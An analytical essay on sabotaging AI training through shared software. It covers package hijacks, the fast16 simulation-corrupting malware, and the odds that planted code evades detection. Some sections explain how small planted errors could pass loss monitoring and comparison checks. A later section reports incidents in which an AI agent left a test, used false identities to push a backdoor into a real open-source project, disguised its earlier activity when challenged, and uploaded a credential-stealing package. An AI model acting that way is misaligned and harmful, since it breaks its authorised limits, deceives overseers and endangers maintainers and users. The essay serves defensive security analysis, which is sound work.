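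An account belonging to the Lightning project also closed one of the warnings to its users within about a minute, and used a meme to tell developers to be silent. Attackers who hold a maintainer's account can suppress discussion on the project's page, but they cannot stop researchers from contacting the registry or writing elsewhere. TanStack's attackers had even less time, because an outside researcher noticed the malicious packages after 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*.

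Such malware is easy to notice because it appears suddenly in a popular package, often has no counterpart in the public source code, and sends data to an unfamiliar server. Security companies scan new releases for these signs. The attackers seem to accept that the malware will be noticed, because they need only a few hours. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first axios infection 89 seconds after the release appeared.

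Many of these early victims are automated systems that fetch the newest version each time they run. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations worked this way. A training cluster that keeps the same versions throughout a run would have avoided all five hijacks, unless somebody rebuilt its software during the few hours when a hijacked version was available.

PyPI now recommends that developers set their installers to ignore packages less than about three days old. Based on the times above, this would have blocked all the 2026 releases, though not necessarily torchtriton, which was available for five days. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to make exceptions for those. The delay would not help against malicious code that remains undiscovered for months.

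### A different operation from altering calculations

A state that wanted to spoil a rival's training runs would need code with almost the opposite properties. It might slightly change a routine that adds or rounds numbers, in the hope of making the trained model slightly worse. The change would have to look like ordinary development, send nothing over the network and, unless the attacker controlled the release process, get past reviewers. It would also have to remain in the code long enough for the rival to adopt it. If the attacker's own developers used the same routine, the change would need a trigger condition.

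None of the compromises described here is an example of such sabotage. The malware in torchtriton, LiteLLM, Lightning and TanStack stole credentials, and the axios malware gave attackers remote access to ordinary computers. Stawinski and Khan could perhaps have changed PyTorch's calculations, but they changed only the title of a release. The few hours that the 2026 hijacks lasted therefore don't indicate how long a change to numerical code would go unnoticed.

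Attackers in these cases did gain access that could have let them do this kind of damage. Lightning's code runs inside the training program, so the people who hijacked it could have tried to interfere with training. They took passwords instead, which are easier to sell and useful within minutes. A thief would have gained nothing from an error in a training run, and even a saboteur would have gained little in less than an hour.

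Other, quieter changes may have gone unnoticed. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its 20 previous releases on PyPI with its public source code, and they all matched. This is good evidence against an earlier hidden upload like the one in xz. The comparison could not reveal a malicious change that LiteLLM's own reviewers had accepted, because that change would also be in the source code.

### Stolen credentials as a first step

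The distinction between theft and sabotage may be too sharp, since credentials stolen in a few hours may remain useful for much longer. Attackers have already used credentials stolen in the attack on Trivy to attack LiteLLM and telnyx, and PyPI expects such attacks to continue for as long as they yield new credentials. Larsen and colleagues estimated that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be in circulation after the attacks of March 2026. An intelligence service could steal credentials itself, or buy them from criminals and avoid carrying out the more conspicuous thefts.

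A saboteur with credentials for a public project could skip the long period of helpful work that Jia Tan put in. A release that doesn't match its source is still easy to identify, so the saboteur would do better to change the source itself. Stawinski and Khan's findings suggest that this was possible in PyTorch in 2023, using two automated accounts. Such a change might look routine. Costa notes that in the wider campaign attackers labelled some of their GitHub commits as the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

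Credentials for a rival's private repositories would be even more valuable. The saboteur could alter the rival's own training code, which nobody else runs, so the sabotage would cause no blowback and need no trigger condition. The TanStack malware came close to making this possible when it entered some of OpenAI's internal repositories, though OpenAI found no sign that the thieves had used what they took or returned to take more.

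The weak point of the plan is that the original theft attracts attention. Once a hijack becomes public, competent victims replace their credentials and examine recent changes, as OpenAI did. A saboteur would have to act before then, or count on victims who are slow or who miss a key. Such victims exist, since the attackers were able to use LiteLLM's publishing credentials five days after the attack on Trivy. But a state that hoped to remain inside a leading laboratory for months would probably prefer a quieter way of getting the same credentials, because this method alerts the whole industry within hours.

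If the attack succeeded, shared software would have provided only the way in. The harmful change would sit in the victim's private code, where only the victim's own engineers could find it. Outside researchers, including the volunteers and security companies that caught the 2026 hijacks, cannot read that code.

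## Fast16 and the secret corruption of scientific calculations

There is no public evidence that any of the package hijacks altered a calculation, but older malware did. In April 2026 the American security company SentinelOne described fast16, a program from 2005 that changed the results of engineering and physics software as it ran. Later analyses found that it interfered mainly with the kind of simulations that nuclear weapon designers use. It stayed out of public view for two decades. However, its operators altered programs on the victim's own machines rather than planting anything in a public upstream project.

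### How fast16 changed results

Fast16 had two main parts. A Windows program installed the malware and copied it to other computers, and a driver, a component that runs inside the operating system's kernel, altered the calculations. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates both parts to the summer of 2005 from timestamps in the files. Timestamps are easy to forge, but the driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, which fits an early date.

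The driver started with the computer and inspected program files as the computer read them from disk. It used 101 rules to recognise certain sequences of instructions and change them in memory. It left the file on the disk unchanged, so an engineer who examined the disk from a clean computer would have found the ordinary program. Most of the changes were of a kind common in malware, but one inserted a block of arithmetic that rescaled numbers in the program's internal tables.

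SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for programs that fitted the rules. Fewer than ten files matched two or more, and all were for specialised work such as structural engineering and physical simulation. The company suggested three candidates: LS-DYNA, an American program that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese package for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese model of water flow.

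A researcher who doubts a result may repeat the calculation on another computer, which would have exposed the sabotage if the second computer was clean. Fast16 made this less likely by copying itself to other Windows machines on the local network, using weak or default administrator passwords. The second computer would then probably make the same error and seem to confirm the first result. However, fast16 did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products. It also stayed inside the local network, so a colleague at another institution could still have got the right answer.

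### Conditions that singled out weapons research

Symantec's *Fast16*, which another American security company published in May 2026, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program. It also worked out when the malware acted. For most of the alterations, the simulation had to meet three conditions:

- The user had chosen one of a few mathematical models, most of which describe high explosives.
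- A quantity in the simulation had reached five times its initial value, so the simulated event was well under way.
- The density of the material had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

Uranium normally has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, it reaches 30 only when an implosion device compresses it. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from April, had already found the second condition. However, its author could not tell what the quantity represented and had no solid evidence of which program was the target.

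Under these conditions, almost everyone else who used the same software would have got correct results, even on an infected machine. A car maker simulating a crash would not normally choose a model of high explosives. A mining engineer might choose one, but rock and steel never come near the required density. Even the weapon designers would have got correct results from most of their work, including short trial calculations, since Symantec found that the tampering began only during full-scale simulations of a blast. Few users would therefore have had reason to complain to the vendor.

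Once the conditions were met, the malware gradually reduced certain results. In the LS-DYNA version, the reported stress in the material fell from its true value at a density of 30 to 1% of that value at 60. If the reduction was linear, as the analysis indicates, the stress was about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 10% too low at 33. The upper figure of 60 only set the slope, so simulations did not have to reach it to be affected. A cruder mechanism, one of three, cut some outputs to a tenth of their value whenever an input fell within a certain range. Symantec does not mention a check for explosives in that case.

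To write such precise conditions, the attackers had to understand the physics and the programs, and know exactly which versions their victims had installed. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and Symantec infers that the attackers kept up with the victims' software for years.

### What the engineers may have noticed

Analysts disagree about what the false results would have led engineers to believe. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that engineers would have seen too little pressure in the uranium core and concluded that a workable design had failed. But when Symantec tested the malware, the uranium appeared more compressed than it should have been, which might have made a bad design look good. TechLetters' *Fast16 sabotaged nuclear simulations*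 leaves both possibilities open. The same run could show both too little pressure and too much compression, because a material that pushes back with less pressure will compress further, so the engineers' conclusion may have depended on which graph they looked at.

The software's users may well have noticed a problem. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zero Day that a reduction of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. The slope in the LS-DYNA version implies that the error would have exceeded that range at a density of 32. Symantec adds that an expert could have spotted inconsistencies because the malware changed single outputs but not related quantities.

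Somebody may have noticed the bad results, because the attackers seem to have added rules for an older version of the software after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, and that the attackers then added rules for that version too. This is speculation, but engineers could plausibly react to bad results that way. Albright doubts that any faulty calculation ended up in real equipment and thinks the likely effect was wasted time and low morale. A state that wants to slow a rival may benefit nearly as much when engineers blame the wrong cause as when they notice nothing.

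### The evidence on author and target

The best evidence about who wrote fast16 comes from files that a group called the Shadow Brokers stole from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published in 2017. The files included a list of drivers that the agency's operators might find on a computer they had broken into. The list helped operators avoid interfering with friendly malware and withdraw if they found another country's. Its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

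The NSA apparently knew about fast16 and did not want its own operators to disturb it. That would be equally true if an ally had written it, and Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely author. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin". SentinelOne found markers from an old version-control system, which it associates with long-serving government or military programmers. This is weak evidence, since many universities and companies had used the same system.

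The case for an Iranian target is also circumstantial. Albright bases it on the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, and says academic publications show that Iranians were using both programs at the time. He cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The malware's date of 2005 is a difficulty, because American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. But Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005, and Albright thinks a smaller effort continued on computers. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reported that many recent Iranian studies probably violate a ban on modelling nuclear explosives, but these studies are weak evidence of what Iran was doing in 2005.

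| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fast16 altered results in LS-DYNA and AUTODYN | The code, and Symantec's tests | Firm |
| Most alterations required an extremely dense material | Conditions in the code | Firm |
| The aim was to hinder nuclear weapon design | The density threshold and the choice of models | Strong inference |
| The United States or an ally wrote it | Mainly the leaked NSA list | Probable |
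| Iran was the target | Timing, uranium and Iranian use of the programs | Probable |
| It delayed a weapons programme | The apparent order of the rules | Speculative |

In late April, before Symantec published its analysis, the Chinese security company Antiy criticised SentinelOne's report in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. Antiy treated American authorship of fast16 as a fact and faulted SentinelOne for only hinting at it. Its main factual objection was to the claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the better-known malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, but its makers had begun preparing it by 2005 and had used it by 2008. Antiy is right, and Zero Day also describes the two operations as contemporaneous.

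Antiy also argued that SentinelOne had published its findings during a period of high tension with Iran in order to advertise American power, and pointed to the company's government contracts. The evidence for that motive is thin. Even if true, the accusation would not change what the code does, and Antiy praised SentinelOne's technical work.

Antiy treated all three of SentinelOne's candidates as confirmed targets and described a campaign against bridges, dams and water systems as well as nuclear research. Symantec's findings make that unlikely, because designing such structures does not involve material denser than uranium. Some of the rules might still fit other simulation programs, so nobody has entirely ruled out a third target.

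### From private machines to a public upstream

Fast16 limited blowback by changing only the copies of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN inside the victim's network, so customers elsewhere had nothing to find. Its trigger conditions also spared most of the work on the victim's machines. Code planted in a public upstream project would have only its trigger conditions to limit blowback, and anyone could read them and perhaps work out the target, as Symantec did from Fast16's compiled code.

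Sabotage that triggers only during a certain type of work is most useful when the attacker's own side does not use the same software for that work. This might not have been true even for fast16. LS-DYNA began at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so putting fast16's code in every copy of the program could have corrupted American simulations too.

The problem is worse in AI because American and Chinese laboratories do much the same work. Sabotage code triggered by the training of a large language model would spare web companies and most universities but would also affect the attacker's own leading laboratories. The attacker would have to identify the rival in some other way or quietly remove the code from its own side's copies.

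Sabotage of an upstream project would survive software updates better than fast16's method. Fast16's rules look for exact sequences of instructions, so they stop working when the program changes, and AI software can change even in the middle of a training campaign, as it did for Apertus. A change to the upstream source code would carry over into each new release until somebody rewrote or removed it.

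### Why training tolerates some errors

Weapon designers who could not set off a test explosion had little to compare their simulations with. AI engineers get constant feedback from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which should fall during training. They can also test the finished model directly. An attacker who corrupts their calculations therefore risks detection by checks that fast16's victims did not have.

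No public case shows what deliberate corruption would do to a large training run. The closest well-studied problem is silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that Google had such disruptions every week or two while training its Gemini models, and that Meta recorded six in a 54-day run.

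Training consists of many small steps. In each step, the model first makes predictions about a batch of text, which is called the forward pass. The backward pass then calculates the gradients used to adjust the model's weights. Gradients are noisy even on perfect hardware because every batch contains different text. A small random error adds a little more noise, and later steps usually correct it.

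Altenbernd and colleagues tested how far this tolerance goes. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU, with and without deliberate faults. The faults were single flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, the operations that take up much of the computing time. Each faulty run used the same data and random choices as a clean one, so any difference came from the faults.

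The effect depended on which bit they flipped. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Errors in the sign or the digits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Errors in the exponent could make a number vastly larger, and the worst produced an invalid value that can spread through later calculations and stop the run. Faults in the backward pass were much more harmful than those in the forward pass because they directly affected the weight updates.

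The damage also depended on how often faults occurred. The smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps without faults, and the same loss when a serious type of fault occurred in one step out of a thousand. The loss rose to 4.33 with faults in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, with a fault about every hundred steps, the models finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind clean runs.

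Large errors tend to be visible. A corrupted gradient can change the weights too much in one step, causing the loss to rise suddenly and then recover, sometimes only partly. Developers already limit this damage by scaling down unusually large gradients. In the experiments, this kept training going but did not remove the spikes in the loss. A spike is only a reason to investigate, since unusual data or poor settings can also cause one.

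Smaller errors are harder to judge from the loss alone. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studied permanent hardware faults, found that the loss often looked normal while the calculations were corrupt. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some errors fade during training while others do lasting damage. The errors with the largest immediate effect were not always the worst. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that the weights drifted from those of the clean run even when the loss did not change. This drift may be harmless, because two healthy runs with different random choices also end up with different weights.

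Meta, writing about its own clusters, is more pessimistic and considers training's natural tolerance for faults inadequate in most realistic cases. It warns that corrupted gradients can go unnoticed for weeks or months, while training appears to progress but the model doesn't improve. The two accounts are compatible, because Meta is concerned with defective chips that keep making errors, and frequent faults also did more damage in the experiments. However, Meta doesn't publish measurements to support its claim. The experiments are also limited, because they used far more faults than real clusters suffer and far smaller models than the leading ones.

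### What routine comparisons would catch

Meta estimates that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand. One of Meta's detection systems tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Another runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. Engineers can also run a few training steps on a model known to behave well to see whether anything goes wrong, or repeat randomly chosen steps on spare machines and stop training if the results differ.

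Most of these methods are good at finding a machine whose results differ from the others'. Sabotaged code in a shared library would normally run on all of them and produce the same wrong result everywhere, much as fast16 was designed to do within a facility. Altenbernd and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation. Their software checks for abnormal changes to the weights and repeats any suspicious step. It slowed training by only about 1% and brought the loss back to the level of the clean runs. This works for a fault that comes and goes, but repeating a step with the same bad code would probably reproduce the error.

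Hardware faults are only a rough proxy for sabotage. They affect particular machines at irregular times, and their effects may partly cancel out. A planted error could push every calculation in the same direction, so the effects would accumulate. It would also be easier to reproduce than an intermittent fault, and engineers who suspected it could test earlier versions of the software until they found one without the problem.

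Accidental software bugs are a closer match. *TTrace* (2025) collected 11 silent bugs from the history of Megatron-LM and another NVIDIA library, all of which made training go wrong without an obvious failure. Its tool found all 11 by comparing values from inside the training run with those from a trusted reference version. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 27 silent bugs from two collections and judged that a tool that tests only the model could not catch 21 of them, mostly because they were in the surrounding software. The samples are small, but they suggest that developers who check only their own model would miss many of these bugs.

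At least one research team has studied this kind of sabotage. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack in which a compromised training library makes a model slightly less accurate. The loss is within the normal variation between runs, and the paper says that victims would struggle to attribute it to an attack without a controlled comparison run.

The most informative comparison would therefore use different software, such as the previous release or an independently written version of the same routine. Engineers could restart from a saved copy of the model and run both versions on the same data. The results would rarely match exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the last digits, so they would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Fast16 altered only full-scale simulations, which shows why small tests can be misleading. Repeating an entire frontier training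 run would be far too expensive, but engineers could afford to repeat a short stretch on the real cluster, which would come much closer to the conditions that might trigger planted code.

An attacker who keeps errors small enough to pass such checks might not achieve much. An error that barely changes the loss has probably done little to slow the rival's training, though it could still weaken abilities that the loss measures poorly. A larger error would do more harm, but the rival's engineers would be more likely to find it. Fast16's makers could accept that risk because their victims had few ways to work out the right answer and, in 2005, little reason to suspect the computer.

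## AI code review and the odds of public detection

Code in a shared project is public, so strangers may find a planted error before the victim's engineers do. AI tools now search open-source software for flaws at very large scale, which should shorten the time that planted code stays hidden. But AI tools also make it easy to write plausible contributions and run false identities. Published figures allow a rough estimate of an attacker's odds of avoiding detection, but most of them concern accidental bugs or crude malware, and careful sabotage may stay hidden longer.

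### A simple model

Suppose the chance that somebody discovers the code is the same every month, q. The chance that it stays hidden for T months is then (1 − q)^T. If q is 5%, the code has a 54% chance of staying hidden for 12 months and a 29% chance for 24. If q is 20%, it has only a 7% chance of staying hidden for 12.

T has to cover the adoption lag as well as the damage. The Apertus project shows how much that lag can vary. Code that reached its training run in a new software bundle might have had to go undetected for about six months, three to arrive and three for the training. Its chance of doing so would have been 74% if q were 5% and 26% if q were 20%. Code in the Linux kernel, where the project was more than two years behind, would have had to go undetected for at least 27 months. For the same values of q, its chances of lasting 27 months would have been 25% and 0.2%.

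In practice q varies over time and between pieces of code. Early users and automated scanners examine a release most closely when it is new. Differences between pieces of code mean that an average can be misleading. If half of all planted code has a 39% monthly chance of discovery and the other half has a 1% chance, the average is 20%, but 44% of the code survives the first year, compared with 7% if all of it had a 20% chance. Attackers with good reason to think their code belongs in the second half have much better odds than they would at the average rate.

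### How long malicious packages and ordinary flaws last

Conspicuous malware usually disappears quickly. PyPI's staff dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, according to PyPI (2025), though these times exclude the period between upload and report. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that the software engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks through packages and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

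A few malicious packages stay available for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting them, mentions one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. PyPI mirrors often keep files that PyPI has deleted, which is probably why *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors. Many Chinese developers install packages from mirrors, so a removal from PyPI may not protect them.

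Ordinary flaws last much longer than most malware. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable JavaScript package and publication of the flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's role in vulnerability research, cites an older estimate that attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers went on for 312 days on average before disclosure. It also cites an estimate that each year other people independently find about 5.7% of the unknown flaws that somebody is privately holding.

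The table converts these figures into monthly chances and adds the median time between a kernel flaw's introduction and its repair, which is 5.4 years. The conversion assumes a constant q.

| Published figure | Implied monthly chance | Hidden after 12 months | Hidden after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately held flaws: 5.7% found by others each year | 0.5% | 94% | 89% |
| npm packages: median of 71 months | 1.0% | 89% | 79% |
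| Long-term Linux kernels: median of 5.4 years | 1.1% | 88% | 77% |
| Flaws already in use by attackers: average of 312 days | 10% | 29% | 9% |

A planted error that passed for an honest mistake would probably have started in the middle rows. It might have moved toward the bottom row once it began to cause damage, because victims would investigate. These rates mostly describe the years before AI tools became good at finding flaws.

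### The backdoors nobody has counted

Researchers can measure how long a backdoor lasted only after somebody finds it, so the known cases make discovery look faster than it is. If five backdoors each had a 20% monthly chance of discovery and five others each had a 1% chance, people would probably find all five of the first group and one of the second within two years. A researcher who studied those six would conclude that most backdoors are found within months, because the other four would be missing from the data. Such a count would have missed fast16 for two decades.

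The known attempts are also weak evidence that existing defences work. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) argues that only luck and manual review stopped them. Besides xz, it cites a 2021 break-in at the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites. The intruders added a backdoor, which developers found before it reached a release.

Developers who find a planted flaw that looks like a mistake will usually fix it and record it as an ordinary bug. The attack would then go undetected, and the attacker could try again elsewhere. Some bugs publicly recorded as accidental may therefore be deliberate, but there is no way to estimate how many.

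### What AI search changed in 2026

Language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, to search important software for flaws. The company also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

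| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models had flagged as possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers had received | 5,087 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 findings, because the reviewed ones are not a random sample: Anthropic gives priority to flaws that appear serious. The firms' total also includes bugs that were already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers received more than 3,000 of the reports without outside review.

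The security company VulnCheck has been the ledger's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with Anthropic's total of 629. It also reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, of which the project rejected 19 as non-vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor. In June, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to judge its figures. The ledger now contains more information, but full details of a finding appear only when its disclosure period ends.

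The criticism is fair about the backlog but weaker when applied to the search itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even if half of the unreviewed findings were false, the models would have found well over 15,000 real flaws within a year.

The total number of recorded vulnerabilities also grew. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records (entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws) from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder. This is a minimum, since most records list no tool, and nobody yet knows how much of the growth is due to AI.

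Old bugs are the most useful comparison for sabotage meant to stay hidden for years. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many serious bugs per month that were at least ten years old as they did in 2025. If the number of such bugs waiting to be found has not changed much, the monthly chance of finding any one of them has risen by about the same factor. A monthly chance (q) of 1% would have risen to between 6% and 11%, and the chance of a bug going unfound for two years would have fallen from 79% to between 6% and 23%.

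That estimate is rough because researchers know the age of most kernel bugs in the catalogue but only 2% to 3% of other bugs, and part of the increase may come from more thorough record-keeping. Still, an attacker planning a two-year operation would be unwise to rely on survival figures from before 2026.

### Different searchers now find the same flaws

If the estimate of 5.7% a year is right, when someone found an unknown flaw, others used to be unlikely to find it within a year. This has changed, at least for the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. He also said that the list now received duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug, and that this had never happened before.

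The kernel's documentation now warns that bugs found with AI appear "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'*. VulnCheck found a similar trend in Anthropic's ledger, where findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when it recorded the duplicates.

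Results from controlled tests are more mixed. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), models received the files containing six bugs that Mythos had apparently found. GPT-5.5 found two of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) concluded that weaker models could rediscover most AI-discovered flaws, but only over several attempts. Spreading the attempts across different models helped further, because the models missed different flaws.

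One clean scan is poor evidence that a package contains nothing harmful, but many clean scans by different people using different models are much better evidence. More people are also searching. Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records credited 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Most of the searching is probably on well-known projects, so a small numerical library that AI laboratories use may still get little attention.

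### Reports waiting for a repair

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of reports from programmes that select and check a smaller number. For Anthropic's reports, the share was 25% with outside review and 5% without it. AI isn't the only cause of the low share, because an older automated system that tests the kernel had a similar problem.

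When vendors fix a reported flaw, they take about as long as they used to. In a sample from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A planted flaw that looked accidental might therefore last three or four months after its discovery, or much longer if its report joined a large backlog of unsorted reports. An obvious backdoor would get priority, as the one in xz did.

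Reports normally go to a project's maintainers, one of whom may be the attacker. Jia Tan, for instance, received Google's automated reports about xz. A malicious maintainer could reject a correct report as a false alarm, and many poor reports would make that rejection more believable.

### Tests on deliberately planted code

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 working attacks in copies of ten real projects, nearly all written in Python, and had six combinations of AI reviewer and model inspect the changes. The reviewers caught 42% to 79% of the attacks when each arrived as a single change. Splitting an attack into several changes made little difference, but hiding it among genuine work under a plausible description lowered detection by 10 to 18 percentage points.

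In one case, a reviewer described the harmful changes correctly but judged them a reasonable compromise between security and convenience. Most of the models were small and cheap, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current frontier models would probably do better. Detection rates are also of little use for judging practical value without false-positive rates, since maintainers soon ignore a tool that keeps flagging harmless changes.

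This kind of review adds one chance of discovery before the code is accepted, separate from the monthly chance (q) afterwards. If review catches 60% of attempts and q is 5%, an attempt has about a 12% chance of being accepted and staying hidden for two years. The two chances are not fully independent, because code that gets past one model during review may also get past similar models later.

A reviewer may also reject a malicious change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) built a set of 89 malicious and 50 harmless changes to measure the difference between rejecting a change and identifying the vulnerability in it. A correct diagnosis matters because it warns other projects about the contributor.

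Source review alone would have missed the xz backdoor, so compiled programs need checking too. Quesma, a software company, hid backdoors in large compiled network programs and asked AI agents to find them. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that the best models from early 2026 found 49% of the backdoors. One of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms.

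A method from Kokkonis and colleagues that doesn't use a language model scored higher. It runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and raises an alarm when the new version makes unusual requests to the operating system that the old one did not. In ten-minute trials, it caught 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. The test set included only 13 backdoored changes.

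Their method relies on a backdoor eventually having to do something outside the program, such as open a file or start another process, but code that made a training calculation slightly wrong would not have to do this. Wang and colleagues' attacks mostly affected web applications, and Quesma's were in network software. None of these three tests used errors in the numerical libraries that train AI models, so their scores are a poor guide to how often that kind of sabotage would be detected. A model that searches for security flaws might miss a biased rounding rule because the rule gives no one access to anything.

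### AI agents as infiltrators

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something close to the xz operation on a real project. *Incident Report* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute, a UK government body, had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise and proposed malicious code to a public open-source project.

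An AI agent spent 34 hours trying to backdoor an open-source project during testing, though nobody had told it to, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When somebody challenged it in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed because a bystander read the code and warned the maintainer, who refused it. The project had no connection with the exercise, so the attack would not have helped the agent even if it had worked.

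The institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and cautions that these came from a few connected episodes under unusual conditions. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The agent used much the same methods as Jia Tan, but in a day and a half. Its haste was probably a weakness, because it had no record of useful work that might have made the maintainer trust it.

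A state could instruct AI agents to be more patient and spend months fixing real bugs in dozens of projects under different names, at a small fraction of the cost of employing people. The backlog of bugs would give them plenty of work that maintainers would welcome. Maintainers who are struggling with AI-generated reports may also be readier to accept help, as Collin was. Nobody has published evidence of such a campaign, but a successful one would look like helpful newcomers.

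An attacker may also need only a short time to do damage. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious Python package to PyPI, believing it was in a simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The code stole credentials from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware.

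AI probably helps attackers most in getting code accepted and defenders most after that. An attacker can test planted code on public AI reviewers before submitting it, but not on future models. Those models will be able to read the code while it remains in the project, and changing it later would attract fresh attention. If q, the monthly chance of public detection, is 1% in the first year and 10% in the second, the code has a 25% chance of lasting both years, compared with 79% if q stays at 1%. An attacker who needs the code to stay hidden for years therefore has to guess how good the next generation of reviewers will be.

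### When the finder keeps quiet

A rival state or laboratory that finds planted code can keep the discovery secret. It can remove the code from its own copies, let the attacker believe the sabotage is working, and watch for signs of who planted the code. If the flaw can be exploited without a private key, the rival can also use it against the attacker's own side.

Suppose that the public and the rival each have an independent 5% monthly chance of finding the code. After two years, there is a 9% chance that neither has found it, and a 21% chance that the rival has and the public has not. The attacker may be unable to tell these two situations apart. If the public still has not found the code by then, there is about a 70% chance that the rival has.

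Organizations that discover sabotage or security flaws sometimes keep quiet about them. The NSA apparently knew about fast16 years before the public did, and Glasswing's partners quietly repair flaws in their own products. But keeping quiet about a flaw in a shared package leaves ordinary users exposed, including the finder's own as well as the attacker's. Others may also soon find the same flaw. Torvalds wrote in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

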